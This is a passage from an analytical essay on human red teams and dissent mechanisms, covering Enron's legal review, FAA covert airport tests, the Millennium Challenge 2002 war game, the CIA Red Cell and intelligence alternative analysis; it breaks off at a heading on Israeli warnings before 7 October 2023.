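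The lawyers interviewed eight Enron officers, six of them executive vice presidents or higher, and two Andersen partners. They spoke to nobody who had left the company. Most of their documents came from the general counsel of the division that ran the deals. When they asked Fastow about the secret promise, he "adamantly" denied it. He had a strong reason to deny it, since such a promise would, as he acknowledged, have ruined the accounting treatment his partnership existed to secure.

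In their letter of 15 October 2001, they called the accounting "creative and aggressive" but reported that no one had reason to think it technically improper, and they advised against a wider investigation by independent lawyers and auditors. The next day Enron announced a charge of $544 million and a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity, both from transactions with LJM2. It restated nearly five years of accounts within a month and filed for bankruptcy less than a month after that.

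The lawyers had noticed the central problem. Under the heading "Potential Bad Cosmetics", they wrote that critics could argue the Raptor deals had no true third party, and that people would ask who ultimately bore the loss if the Raptors could not pay what they owed. But the lawyers had agreed not to examine the accounting, so they could treat these issues only as a risk of bad publicity and lawsuits.

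William Powers and his colleagues concluded that the result "was largely predetermined by the scope and nature of the investigation". A Senate committee had also used the word "predetermined" about Team B. Team B's sponsors had stacked the team against the people under review, while at Enron the managers under review captured the investigation before it began, by choosing a friendly firm and agreeing with it what not to ask.

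Max Hendrick, one of the two partners, testified at Lay's trial in 2006 that many of Watkins's concerns came from office gossip and footnotes in the financial reports, according to Associated Press' *Outside law firm probed complaints*. Powers and his colleagues agreed that she had some facts wrong, but found her right about several important matters. Lay and Derrick had meant the review to be preliminary. A quick first look is reasonable if it errs towards looking further, but this one erred towards stopping. A better review would probably not have saved the company, since nearly all the Raptor deals were complete before Watkins wrote, but it might have alerted investors some weeks earlier.

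Powers and his colleagues said they had not been asked to investigate the Vinson & Elkins review and had not done so, which makes their verdict on it more an informed opinion than a finding. They had conflicts too. One of them, Herbert Winokur, had chaired the board's finance committee, which approved Enron's dealings with LJM2 in 1999. CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) quoted Andersen's managing partner dismissing their work as "nothing more than a self-review". Andersen was defending itself, so its complaint deserves some skepticism, but it was right about Winokur. The committee nevertheless reported that Enron had overstated its earnings by almost $1 billion in little more than a year. Unlike the lawyers, it had examined the transactions in detail with the help of accountants.

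### Buffett's second adviser

Warren Buffett, chairman of the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, proposed addressing such conflicts by changing how advisers are paid. When a company considers buying another, its directors usually hear from an investment bank, which typically earns almost nothing unless the deal is completed (Sorkin, 2010, *Buffett Casts a Wary Eye on Bankers*). Buffett's letter to shareholders for 2009 advised directors to hire a second adviser to argue against the deal, "with its fee contingent on the deal not going through". Otherwise, he advised against asking someone who would profit from a deal whether to make it.

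The passage, reproduced by The Investments Blog (2010), is about acquisitions that a company pays for with its own shares. If those shares trade at half their real value, a $1 billion purchase costs the existing owners $2 billion. Buffett wrote that in more than fifty years on boards he had never heard bankers or managers discuss the true value of what the company was giving up. The D&O Diary highlighted this remark in its commentary. His second adviser would have good reason to bring up the shares' true value.

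The proposal creates the opposite bias, because an adviser who is paid only if the deal falls through will oppose good deals as well as bad ones. Directors therefore learn nothing from his opposition itself, but they can learn from his arguments, since he has a motive to look for flaws that the bank has a motive to overlook. They also know exactly how he is biased, and they hear from the other side at the same meeting. None of this was true of Vinson & Elkins, whose letter looked like an outside opinion.

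A fee for winning also gives the devil's advocate a reason to keep arguing. An ordinary advocate gains nothing by winning and may stop once he has said enough to satisfy the chairman. But it is doubtful that the fee makes him more persuasive. Nemeth's participants discounted an advocate who had been asked to disagree, and directors may discount one who collects several million dollars if they believe him. Her experiments varied what the dissenter believed but did not test the effect of paying him.

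The payment rule causes a problem when a deal is bad only because of its price. Suppose a target is worth $10 billion and the company is about to pay $11 billion. The most useful advice may be to offer $9 billion, but if the seller accepts, the deal goes through and the second adviser earns nothing. He is better off arguing that the target is worthless. A fixed fee would remove that temptation, but it would also give him less reason to argue hard against the deal.

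The second adviser would also need evidence, and most information about a proposed acquisition comes from the managers who want it. Unless the directors hire him themselves and insist that he sees everything the bank sees, he will be arguing from documents selected by supporters of the deal.

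## 2001–2002: airport security tests and the Millennium Challenge war game

Two American government red teams of this period had plenty of evidence but changed little. One carried fake bombs past airport screeners for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulated airline security until late 2001. The other crippled a simulated US fleet in the Pentagon's most expensive war game up to then.

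### The FAA's covert testers

The FAA set up its Red Team in 1990, after the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103. The team tested airport security rather than strategy, but its history shows what can happen to findings that nobody can dismiss as opinion. At any time it had four to eight agents, who travelled to airports in the United States and abroad and tried to get past their security.

Airlines were then responsible for screening, and most screeners worked for contractors. The FAA's field offices also tested the screeners, under rules meant to be fair to the airlines. A field inspector had to put the fake bomb in an uncluttered bag, turned so the X-ray operator could easily see it. The Red Team hid its fake bombs among other objects, as a terrorist would.

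Bogdan Dzakovic, who joined the team in 1995, later told the commission on the September 11 attacks that the team had breached security "up to 90% of the time" (Dzakovic (2003), in *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic*), which is a maximum, not an average. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002) examined the team's files and gave no overall rate, but found that the team had reported high failure rates throughout its existence.

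The worst known result came from Frankfurt in 1996, where the team planned 60 tests of the X-ray screening of checked bags. The screeners missed all of the first 13 fake bombs. The FAA paused the tests to let the American airlines improve, then resumed a few months later, and the screeners missed another 18. Admiral Cathal Flynn, the FAA's head of security, then ended the project. Little information was lost by stopping early, because screeners who caught even one bomb in ten would have had less than a 4% chance of missing 31 in a row.

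After each trip, the team sent a written report to headquarters. Headquarters wrote letters of correction to the airlines and passed summaries to the field offices, which supervised the airlines day to day. But the field offices typically saw neither the letters nor the airlines' replies, and headquarters did not track whether anyone had fixed the problems. The FAA also considered the findings unsuitable for enforcement proceedings, because the team's methods went beyond the standard criteria that the contractors knew. Some fines followed, according to the inspector general, but in general an airline risked more by failing the easy standard test than by failing the team's realistic one.

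### What Dzakovic alleged

After September 11, Dzakovic complained to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that handles whistle-blowers' disclosures. He alleged that Flynn and the team's manager, Leo Boivin, had suppressed bad results to protect the airlines. He said they had told agents not to return to airports that did especially badly, and that from August 1999 Boivin had made agents warn local FAA staff before testing a type of explosives scanner.

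The inspector general investigated and found no evidence of a cover-up. Boivin said he had required the warnings because agents kept arriving to find the scanners broken or unstaffed, and the failure rate rose slightly after the warnings began. Dzakovic answered that most agents had ignored the order and that the test objects had become harder to spot, in which case the change in the failure rate is very weak evidence about the effect of the warnings.

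The inquiry also found that FAA headquarters had expected the Frankfurt screeners to fail and had ordered the tests to get data that would persuade Congress to pay for better scanners. Dzakovic blamed inattentive operators, a problem new scanners would not necessarily fix. FAA staff did retrain the airlines' screeners with X-ray pictures of the bags they had missed, but nobody told the Red Team. So the agency could act on the team's results, at least when they supported something it already wanted.

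In a March 2003 letter to the president, the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003) accepted that the inspector general had not found deliberate suppression, but concluded that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the team and thereby endangered the public. The inspector general had used the milder phrase "programmatic weaknesses". The Special Counsel also complained that the new Transportation Security Administration had not named any responsible manager and had kept every former Red Team member out of its covert testing, although the inquiry had blamed their superiors.

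The finding of no cover-up is not conclusive. One possible witness on the advance warnings declined an interview, citing fear of retaliation. Dzakovic says in AviationPros' *Ex-Employee Says FAA Warned before 9/11* that team members had approached the inspector general's office before the attacks, but no one acted. If so, the office was investigating warnings it had received itself. But it had published critical audits of airport security for several years, so it had no obvious wish to protect the FAA.

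On this evidence, the failure was mainly neglect rather than capture, since the inquiry found no proof that managers had removed or blocked findings. The harm caused by this neglect is harder to judge. Three of the team's four main kinds of test concerned luggage, and the September 11 hijackers did not need to get a bomb on board. When the inspector general's staff ran their own covert tests after the attacks, they still found many of the weaknesses the team had reported.

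### Sinking the fleet

Congress ordered the Millennium Challenge 2002 war game to explore how American forces would fight after 2010. U.S. Joint Forces Command, the headquarters that developed ways for the services to fight together, spent two years and $250 million on it. About 13,500 people took part between 24 July and 15 August 2002, at 17 simulation sites and nine sites with live troops.

The game was set in 2007. Its main subject was "rapid decisive operations", a concept that relied on two others. Effects-based operations combined military, diplomatic and information measures to produce chosen effects on an enemy. Operational net assessment meant building a database of how the enemy's systems depended on one another, so that commanders would know where to strike.

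*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) reconstructs the game from the Command's report and interviews with most of the senior officials. General Buck Kernan, who led the Command, personally chose Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, to lead the 90-person opposing force, Red. The American side, Blue, had 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell. Van Riper already distrusted the concepts and the Command. In the Command's game the year before, the controllers had told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were. The Command then told Congress that the game had supported its concepts. When Van Riper protested, he was promised that the next game would be honest. Kernan said publicly that it would be "free play" and that Red could win.

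Blue opened with an ultimatum that ended by demanding surrender. Van Riper concluded that Blue would attack no matter what he did, so he attacked first. He used couriers for sensitive orders, and his airfields signalled aircraft with lights, which gave Blue little radio traffic to intercept. His forces fired missiles from land, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft, while speedboats packed with explosives rammed the fleet. The attack overwhelmed the fleet's defences in five or ten minutes, as he remembered it.

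Zenko counts 19 ships sunk, including the aircraft carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships. According to an article from the newsletter *Inside the Pentagon*, reposted on OODA Loop, the fleet Van Riper struck had only 16 ships. The most detailed record is Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which includes a table by a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare. The table separates ships destroyed from ships put out of action, so 19 may overstate the number sunk. The officer later learned that the simulation had wrongly prevented some of Blue's defensive missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles. When he removed every hit by an air-launched missile, only one ship was spared, the cruiser *Antietam*.

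The controllers ruled that Blue had lost four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship, and returned the rest of the fleet to the game. According to Van Riper, they worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue [joint task force] to continue the exercise".

### Restrictions on Red

Some restrictions were in place before the attack. The controllers had let Blue's ships and advance units reach the Gulf before play began, without interference from Red. Red could not start significant offensives at night, because the organisers lacked the staff to run the game around the clock. Blue also had weapons that did not exist. By Van Riper's count, it fired 67 more missile interceptors than it could have had in 2007, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early.

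After the attack, the controllers began to decide the outcome of the fighting themselves. On 29 July they changed the night rules so that Blue could start a land battle and Red could not. The same day, the exercise director began bypassing Van Riper and sending orders to his chief of staff. Red's air defences threatened a planned airborne landing, so one order was for Red to leave its remaining radars on so that Blue could find and destroy them. If Blue's strikes failed, the controllers would "turn 'em off" and the landing would go ahead anyway.

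The controllers also forbade Red to fire on the transport aircraft. They refused Van Riper's request to use chemical weapons if Blue invaded the mainland, saying it did not fit his character's mindset, though he said it was clearly part of the character he had been given. Six days into the exercise he stepped down as commander and became an adviser.

The controllers continued to script the game without him. On 5 August Blue worked out that it could not gather enough force to take four defended islands, so the controllers had Red surrender two of them. Blue could not find Red's commander either, and the controllers gave Blue his location every day until 9 August, when he was scheduled to die in the game.

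Van Riper was not a neutral witness, since he had wanted to win outright and discredit the concepts, and he called his own assessments subjective. But he gave the organisers' reasons for many of the restrictions and rated several restrictions as minor. The Command also confirmed his main charge, writing in its final report that it had restricted Red "to the point where the end state was scripted" and that this ensured Blue's victory.

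### The organisers' reply

Kernan had a good reason to restart the game. Congress wanted live forces as well as simulation, and the live forced entry had to happen within a set 36-hour window. Soldiers of the 82nd Airborne Division and Marines had interrupted their normal training for it and were waiting at Fort Bragg, Fort Irwin and off San Diego. Their part of the exercise would have made no sense without a fleet. "I didn't have a lot of choice," Kernan told Zenko. "I had to do the forcible entry piece."

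He also had a list of concepts to assess, and he later insisted that the event was "first and foremost" an experiment (*IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006)). If the game had ended with the opening attack, $250 million would have bought a few days of evidence on one concept and none on many of the others. Experimenters often repeat a trial that ends early, and this isn't fraud. Kernan said he regretted using the words "free play". His deputy denied that anyone had manipulated the results, and General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in Nextgov's *Intercepts* (2002) that "the money was well spent".

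Zenko, though critical of the exercise, defends the refloating in Jones, *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, which puts the live forces at a fifth of the participants. The U.S. Naval Institute's magazine article *War Game Raises Questions* (2002) doubted that many of the 13,500 participants were live troops and compared the restart to Japan's war games before Midway. Even a fifth would be about 2,700 people, enough to make cancellation expensive.

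The timetable explains the refloating and probably most of the orders of 29 July, when the controllers wrote that Blue faced "a real world event". The airborne landing was apparently due the following night. The timetable does not explain the island surrender a week later as well, because the controllers ordered that to simplify Blue's planning.

The schedule was a reason to run the game again, but some officials also gave a reason to disregard the result. Kernan told Van Riper that he was playing out of character and that a real enemy would never have done what he did.

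### When a restart becomes theatre

A restart is legitimate if the organisers record the first result, report it to the people who will decide on the plan, and let it count against the plan. The Millennium Challenge organisers could have recorded that the concepts had failed their first trial, then refloated the ships so that the paratroopers could jump. That would have satisfied Congress and kept the exercise on schedule without losing any evidence.

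U.S. Joint Forces Command recorded the defeat in its *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, which described how Red had caught Blue off guard, partly because Blue had kept to familiar tactics. But Jones notes that the report called the loss of the carrier group only "moderately unsuccessful". Its summary also described the exercise as the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date", which is hard to reconcile with a scripted ending.

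The defeat seems to have been reported less clearly as the results went up to senior officials. At the Command's request, a panel of the Defense Science Board (2003) heard short briefings on the results, but it did not examine how the Command had designed or run the game. The panel wrote that the briefers had not made clear how far the game had included threats to American access to the region. Red's attack on the fleet was such a threat. The panel also complained that the briefers had mixed what happened with their own opinions, and advised them to start with a simple "good/bad/ugly" account of the fight. Its members could presumably have read about the sinkings in the newspapers. Rumsfeld asked Kernan which lessons from the exercise might apply to Iraq, but Zenko judges that Rumsfeld and other senior officials could not or would not hear the bad news.

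It is less certain whether the defeat counted against the concepts. Zenko says officials emphasised at press conferences that the exercise had validated all 11 major concepts. But in September Kernan picked out two key concepts for "immediate investment" and said that others needed more work (Nextgov's *Millennium Challenge IDs systems* (2002)). By the end of October the Command had rated effects-based operations "Needs refinement", according to the blog post *X. Did MC 02 validate anything, or was Van Riper right?* (2006). It isn't clear that the fleet's loss affected that rating.

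Red's surprise attack should have counted at least against operational net assessment. Van Riper's report quotes an intelligence summary from nine days before the game began. According to the summary, Red seemed to be training to hit an important American ship with several kinds of missile at nearly the same moment. Blue had this warning and was still surprised, which is the sort of failure the database was supposed to prevent.

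Refloating the fleet was therefore defensible, but much of what followed was staged. Bell still learned from the attack. He admitted that Red had "sunk my damn navy", and by his own estimate he later ordered the creation of at least 20 red teams. His side also fended off Red's later attacks, but that is weak evidence of a better defence because the controllers were restricting Red.

Van Riper gave six copies of his report to the Command's senior leaders and never received a reply. The *Army Times* obtained an email in which he described his concerns and published the story in August 2002. His report stayed secret until April 2024, when the Pentagon released part of it in response to a request Jones had filed in 2013.

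## 2001 to today: the CIA Red Cell and compulsory alternative analysis

George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, created the CIA's Red Cell within two days of the September 11 attacks. Marchio thinks the lessons of Colby's failed challenge mechanism helped bring it about. Three years later Congress required all the intelligence agencies to conduct alternative analysis.

### A licence to provoke

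The CyberWire's *The Red Cell* says Tenet staffed the unit with people willing to take their analysis "to a whole new zip code". It dates the unit's creation to 13 September, while Peter Clement, a former senior CIA manager, gives 12 September in *Impact of Intelligence Integration on CIA Analysis* (2021). The cell was small and consisted mainly of CIA analysts. An account quoted by the blog Isegoria also lists a National Security Agency analyst and a CIA case officer. Managers picked each member for analytical ability, creativity and an unusual way of thinking. Carmen Medina, a senior CIA analyst, thought the early group was too male and too white, and therefore lacked perspectives from the developing world.

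The Red Cell's members began with terrorist threats and later wrote three-page memos on most regions and subjects. "The View from Usama's Cave" imagined what Osama bin Laden might be thinking. According to a box on the front of a later memo, the cell's orders were to "provoke thought and offer an alternative viewpoint". Such a paper does not commit the CIA to anything, so the members can explore an idea for which they have almost no evidence.

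The same freedom makes the papers easy to ignore. An official who reads that bin Laden might try to sink the American economy does not learn how likely this is, and no analyst has to reply. A paper from Israel's Control Department at least contradicted a particular assessment, so the analysts who wrote the assessment could see that they had been challenged. Some senior CIA analysts resented non-experts questioning their work, and others later admitted envying the cell's freedom.

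Outsiders can't measure the Red Cell's influence, because nearly all its papers are secret. A former member of a red team at US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, described in War on the Rocks how planners there responded to his team's work. In 2013 the command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban and that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would soon fall. The team challenged both assumptions. The planners acknowledged the alternatives but had no clear process for turning them into contingency plans. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024. This is one participant's account of two challenges that proved right, and he may have left out others that proved wrong.

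Clement wrote in September 2021 that the Red Cell "continues to this day". In September 2026 Robert Ovelmen, one of its first co-chiefs, co-wrote *Navigating a More Uncertain World*, a Cipher Brief article on the unit's lessons. The CIA does not appear to have announced the unit's closure, but a secret unit can shrink or lose its independence without outsiders noticing.

### The memo on European voters

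The CIA Red Cell paper *Afghanistan* (2010) is dated 11 March, and WikiLeaks published it about two weeks later. The Dutch government had just fallen over its troop commitment in Afghanistan, and the paper considered whether the same dispute could spread to France and Germany, which had the third and fourth largest contingents in the NATO force. About 80% of people polled there opposed sending more troops, but at most 1.3% named Afghanistan as their country's most urgent issue, so their leaders could disregard the opposition. The paper warned that a summer of heavy casualties might turn indifference into active hostility.

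That was a proper job for a red cell, since allied governments were counting on public apathy and the memo explained how that might fail. But most of the remaining pages were about persuading voters. The Red Cell suggested telling the French that the Taliban would roll back girls' education, and Germans that defeat could expose them to terrorism, opium and refugees, and it recommended Afghan women as messengers. It also thought President Obama could appeal to Europeans directly, because support for larger deployments rose from 4% to 15% in France, and from 7% to 13% in Germany, when pollsters mentioned that he had asked for them.

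The memo does not consider whether the voters might be right about the war, or how the United States would manage if its allies left. It also barely examines its own advice on persuasion. For example, Europeans who believed that Afghans opposed the NATO force were more likely to oppose taking part in it, and the Red Cell inferred that publicising Afghan support would help. But people who already disliked the war may have been more willing to believe that Afghans disliked it too.

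WikiLeaks called the memo a recipe for manipulating public opinion in allied countries, and the German broadcaster DW headlined its report *War Marketing* (2010). The scholars Hynek and Marton considered it only a mediocre analysis of French and German sensitivities. Both descriptions seem fair, since the memo tested one assumption about the politics of the war and then helped promote the war.

There is no sign that the officials running the war ordered or edited the memo, so it is better evidence of drift than of capture. A small unit that wants busy officials to read its work has a reason to offer advice they will find useful, such as how to achieve what they already want. But this is a single paper, which a leaker chose, and the rest of the cell's work may have been quite different.

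### The interrogation programme

According to the box on the memo, the Red Cell covered "the full range of analytic issues". The box didn't mention the CIA's own operations, and the most controversial of these never had a proper independent challenge. From 2002 the agency held terrorism suspects in secret prisons and interrogated some of them using methods that included waterboarding. In 2004 the CIA's inspector general recommended a review of how well each technique worked.

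The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded, in a study whose summary was published in December 2014, that the CIA had never credibly assessed whether its interrogation techniques worked. Some of the internal assessments came from officers who had helped to develop and manage the interrogation programme, and others from contractors with a financial interest in continuing it. In 2005 the agency asked two outsiders to assess the programme as a whole, which was a broader and easier question than the inspector general's. One relied heavily on the programme's staff for facts and admitted to lacking the expertise to judge the techniques, but still called the programme a great success. The other said there was no objective way to tell whether the techniques worked.

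The committee's Republicans dissented from the study and the CIA disputed much of it, but the agency conceded that it had not done a comprehensive, independent analysis of effectiveness. This failure was partly excusable, because nobody can know what a prisoner would have said under different treatment, and testing the techniques experimentally on prisoners would have been indefensible. Still, an independent reviewer could have checked the agency's cables to see whether a prisoner gave particular information before or after harsh treatment, as the Senate's staff later did. The programme's managers avoided that check because the people assessing the programme either worked on it or depended on those who did. This capture occurred even though the CIA had a unit dedicated to contrarian analysis.

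### Alternative analysis becomes a duty

In December 2004, after the intelligence failures over September 11 and Iraqi weapons, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act. The act created a director of national intelligence to oversee all the intelligence agencies, and required the director to make someone responsible for ensuring that they conducted alternative analysis, commonly called "red-team analysis". But the agencies had to do this only "as appropriate", which left them plenty of discretion.

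Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, made the duty a standard for ordinary papers. Analysts should identify and assess plausible alternatives to their main judgement, particularly when the uncertainty is large or when an unlikely event would have serious consequences. The standard covers far more papers than a small red cell could. But the analyst who wrote the judgement usually writes the alternative too, and can satisfy the rule with a paragraph that nobody takes seriously.

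The agencies also taught analysts structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures meant to expose the reasoning behind a judgement. In one, analysts list rival explanations and mark which evidence counts against each. A 2009 government training primer includes devil's advocacy and "Team A/Team B", the method of the 1976 experiment, among the techniques.

Artner, Girven and Bruce worked for RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon. Their *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016) found that the agencies had expanded their use of the techniques without systematically evaluating them. Their pilot study covered 63 finished intelligence products, according to an online summary of the report. Products that used the techniques generally addressed a broader range of possible outcomes and implications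 than those that didn't. In some cases, though, readers could not see the key assumptions or the logic behind a technique, which the techniques are supposed to reveal.

A broader range of outcomes is useful only if some of the additional outcomes matter. The pilot did not establish that the papers were more accurate or that they led to better decisions. Analysts had also chosen whether to use a technique, and they may choose one when a question already has several plausible answers. In that case the question, not the technique, would explain the broader range. Artner and colleagues proposed larger reviews, interviews with authors and readers, and controlled experiments under realistic conditions. More than a decade after Congress made alternative analysis compulsory, there was still no good evidence that these ways of doing it worked.

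### What Obama did with the bin Laden estimates

In the spring of 2011 the CIA suspected that bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The National Counterterrorism Center, which combines intelligence from several agencies, assembled a small red team to recheck the case, and its members were less sure than the analysts who had built it. WUSF (2014), citing books by Peter Bergen and Mark Bowden, gives several estimates of the probability that he was there: 90 or 95% from the lead CIA analyst, 60% from the CIA deputy director, and 40% from some other analysts. The lowest estimate in any account is about 30%.

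The people assessing whether bin Laden was in Abbottabad mostly disagreed about how to interpret the same circumstantial evidence. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, was thinking of Iraq. He believed the circumstantial case that Iraq had illegal weapons had been stronger than the case that bin Laden was in Abbottabad, and it had still been wrong.

Obama found the discussion confusing and later complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". A week after the raid, he told a television interviewer that it had been "a 55-45 situation". In other accounts, he decided that the odds were basically a coin flip.

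Friedman and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argued that a range of probabilities can always be condensed into a single number, which is clearer and logically no different. Suppose the president thinks it equally likely that the optimists are right at 90% and that the sceptics are right at 40%. The probability that a raid finds bin Laden is then

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 65%.

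A president who hears "between 40 and 90%" and one who hears "65%" should therefore make the same choice if they have to decide immediately. The average of 95, 60 and 40% is also 65%. A president who trusted the lead analyst as much as the other two combined would get about 73%. He could reach 50% only by giving most of the weight to the sceptics, which may be justified but should be a deliberate choice.

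Averaging is sensible here because the estimates rested on much the same evidence. It would be too cautious if two analysts had worked from separate evidence. If both started at 50% and each found an independent clue that raised the probability to 70%, the two clues together would justify odds of (7/3) × (7/3), which is a probability of about 84%.

The range tells the president something extra only if he can wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser proposed that analysts use "confidence" to mean how far an estimate might move in response to new information. Suppose, with invented values, that finding bin Laden is worth 3 units and raiding the wrong house costs 2. A raid then makes sense whenever the probability is above 40%, and at 65% its expected value is

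0.65 × 3 − 0.35 × 2 = 1.25.

Now suppose that another month of surveillance has a 60% chance of raising the estimate to 95% and a 40% chance of lowering it to 20%. If it falls, Obama cancels the raid and gets nothing. The expected value of waiting is

0.60 × (0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 2) + 0.40 × 0 = 1.65.

Waiting is better if the risk that bin Laden moves or the secret gets out lowers the expected value by less than 0.40 units. If more surveillance could only shift the estimate to 60 or 70%, Obama would order the raid either way, so he should not wait. He therefore needed his advisers to estimate both the probability that bin Laden was in the compound and how far it might change. They gave him several different probabilities, and he took the spread as a sign that nobody knew.

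*The Point Of Probabilities*, from the website of the economist John Kay, disputes Friedman and Zeckhauser's reading of Obama. It argues that he meant he had to decide without knowing, not that the odds were 50–50. His complaint about disguised uncertainty supports that reading, but his "55-45" supports Friedman and Zeckhauser's. Either way, he had to decide whether the odds were good enough for a raid, and saying that they were implies at least a rough probability.

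Bin Laden was in the compound, but a single outcome can't show whether 95% or 40% was the right estimate. The red team's review was still more than a formality, because the president heard its doubts before he ordered the raid, and a lower estimate could have changed his mind.

### A review ordered by Trump's CIA director

An assessment from Obama's last weeks in office tested the rule about alternatives. On 6 December 2016 he ordered the agencies to assess Russia's interference in that year's election. They judged that President Vladimir Putin wanted to undermine faith in American democracy, denigrate Hillary Clinton, and help Donald Trump win. Trump has called Russian interference a hoax. In May 2025 his CIA director, John Ratcliffe, ordered a review that focused particularly on the third claim, that Putin had "aspired" to help Trump.

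The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) describes a rushed process. The main authors had less than a week to write the assessment and less than two days to coordinate it with other agencies. Two agencies with an obvious interest in the subject, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department's intelligence bureau, took no part. One business day before the only coordination meeting, CIA director John Brennan told the workforce that he and the heads of other agencies already had a "strong consensus".

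The assessment explored no alternative explanation on the disputed point, although Directive 203 had been in force for nine years. NSA had mentioned the possibility of a different judgement and settled on moderate confidence, while the CIA and the FBI chose high confidence. The assessment also left out credible reports suggesting that Putin was more ambivalent about who won. At the FBI's insistence, the agency heads attached a summary of the Steele dossier, a set of unverified allegations about Trump and Russia. The CIA's head of analysis had warned that this risked the credibility of the whole paper. People inside the agencies raised the right objections, but the directors overrode some of them and the timetable left no time to address others.

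The reviewers nevertheless called the assessment as a whole defensible and praised much of its tradecraft, including its 173 intelligence reports and 74 open-source citations. They thought the third claim warranted "moderate" rather than "high" confidence. They checked the raw intelligence behind the most important report and confirmed that the authors' interpretation fitted it best. The drafters consistently told the reviewers that they had not felt pressure to reach particular conclusions.

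Ratcliffe was not a neutral sponsor. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that as a Republican congressman he had aggressively questioned Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference, and that as director of national intelligence he later declassified Russian material about Democrats while acknowledging that it might not be true. The CIA's announcement (2025) stressed that the reviewers were career professionals with decades of experience. That is a good reason to trust their competence, but they were not independent, because they worked for Ratcliffe.

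The reviewers' favourable findings deserve the most weight because their director presumably didn't want them. The criticisms need more checking, but many rest on dates and emails that congressional investigators also had. The suggestion that the White House may have had a political motive for the deadline is weaker, because Obama was about to leave office and could reasonably have doubted that his successor would finish the job.

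Ratcliffe then described the review as more damning than it was. Babel's *In a new report, the CIA supports the conclusion that Russia helped* notes that he did not mention that it confirmed the earlier findings, and wrote that officials under Obama had manipulated intelligence. Ratcliffe defended his work by saying it helped end the "weaponization" of intelligence, according to The Washington Times (2025). Renée DiResta, who studies propaganda, accused him in *Retconning ‘Russiagate’* (2025) of encouraging people to rewrite history. Brian Taylor, a political scientist at Syracuse University, said in Maxwell School's summary of an Associated Press interview (2025) that the review did not change or even address the underlying evidence. That is slightly too strong, since the reviewers checked the key report, though they did not reinvestigate what Russia had done.

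Publication let readers compare the review with its sponsor's account of it. An earlier review might have been better. The CIA's analysts routinely examine their work on controversial subjects, but according to the review, they didn't examine this work at the time because it was too politically sensitive. So a director with a stake in the answer took up the question more than eight years later.

In August 2025 Trump dismissed the officer who had coordinated the 2016 assessment, according to *Trump fires senior CIA analyst on Russia* (Diakonov, 2025), which cited *The Economist*. In February 2026 Ratcliffe withdrew or ordered major revisions to 19 older reports. Kew (2026) wrote in *CIA Retracts 19 Different Intelligence Reports After Review Found Leftist Political Bias* that the President's Intelligence Advisory Board had examined hundreds of reports before the agency acted. The same board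 had campaigned for Team B under an earlier, longer name.

Ratcliffe said the reports fell short of the CIA's standards of impartiality. The three the agency released concerned women in white extremist movements, gay and transgender activists in the Middle East, and contraception. In *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* (2026), Joseph Stabile examined the first report and argued that its analysis was strong and its retraction political. Three examples can't show whether the board looked equally hard for bias in the other direction.

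A former CIA analytic manager who worked in Trump's White House in 2025 wrote in Lawfare that the administration had publicly fired senior officers and revoked clearances for dissent. Directive 203 still requires analysts to set out alternatives, but an analyst who has seen colleagues lose their jobs may choose alternatives that won't upset anyone powerful.

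## 2023: the Israeli office's warnings before October 7

On 7 October 2023, roughly 5,000 fighters from Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad attacked southern Israel from Gaza. *Knesset takes step toward state inquiry into Oct. 7 attack* (Benson, 2026) reports that they killed about 1,200 people and abducted 252. Israel had created its Control Department after the surprise attack of October 1973 to catch mistaken assessments like the one that preceded the 2023 attack. The department's head did challenge that assessment, by his own account four times in the weeks before the attack, but without effect.

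### A civilian and a few reservists

The department had once employed very experienced officers under a colonel. By the time of the attack it had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists, according to Hanauer and Connell's *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (2024), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Reservists have little chance of promotion to lose, so they may speak more freely than serving officers. But they probably have less influence with generals, and they have less time to search through raw reports.

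The department had also lost its readers' attention. Yossi Kuperwasser, the former head of the research division, describes this in *הסערה המושלמת* ("The Perfect Storm"), an essay on the intelligence failure. He says the main reason was that readers knew the department's contrary assessments might not express what its staff believed. Managers in Washington had predicted this problem in 1974, when they objected to artificial dissent.

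Kuperwasser also points to military intelligence's declining interest in warning of war. In a Hebrew essay, Guterman, Siman-Tov and Eiran trace how such warning disappeared from Israel's security thinking over decades. In 2015 Herzi Halevi, who was then head of military intelligence and was the army's chief of staff when Hamas attacked, said that the role of intelligence in war had changed from classic warning to supporting the forces.

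Two other tools from the 1970s had fallen out of use long before 2023. One was a daily discussion of warning in the research division. The other was a list of enemy actions that analysts had to warn about even if they could think of an innocent explanation. Such a list would have been valuable in September 2023, because an analyst who was sure that Hamas wanted quiet would still have had to report that it was behaving like an army preparing to attack.

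### Four warnings in seven days

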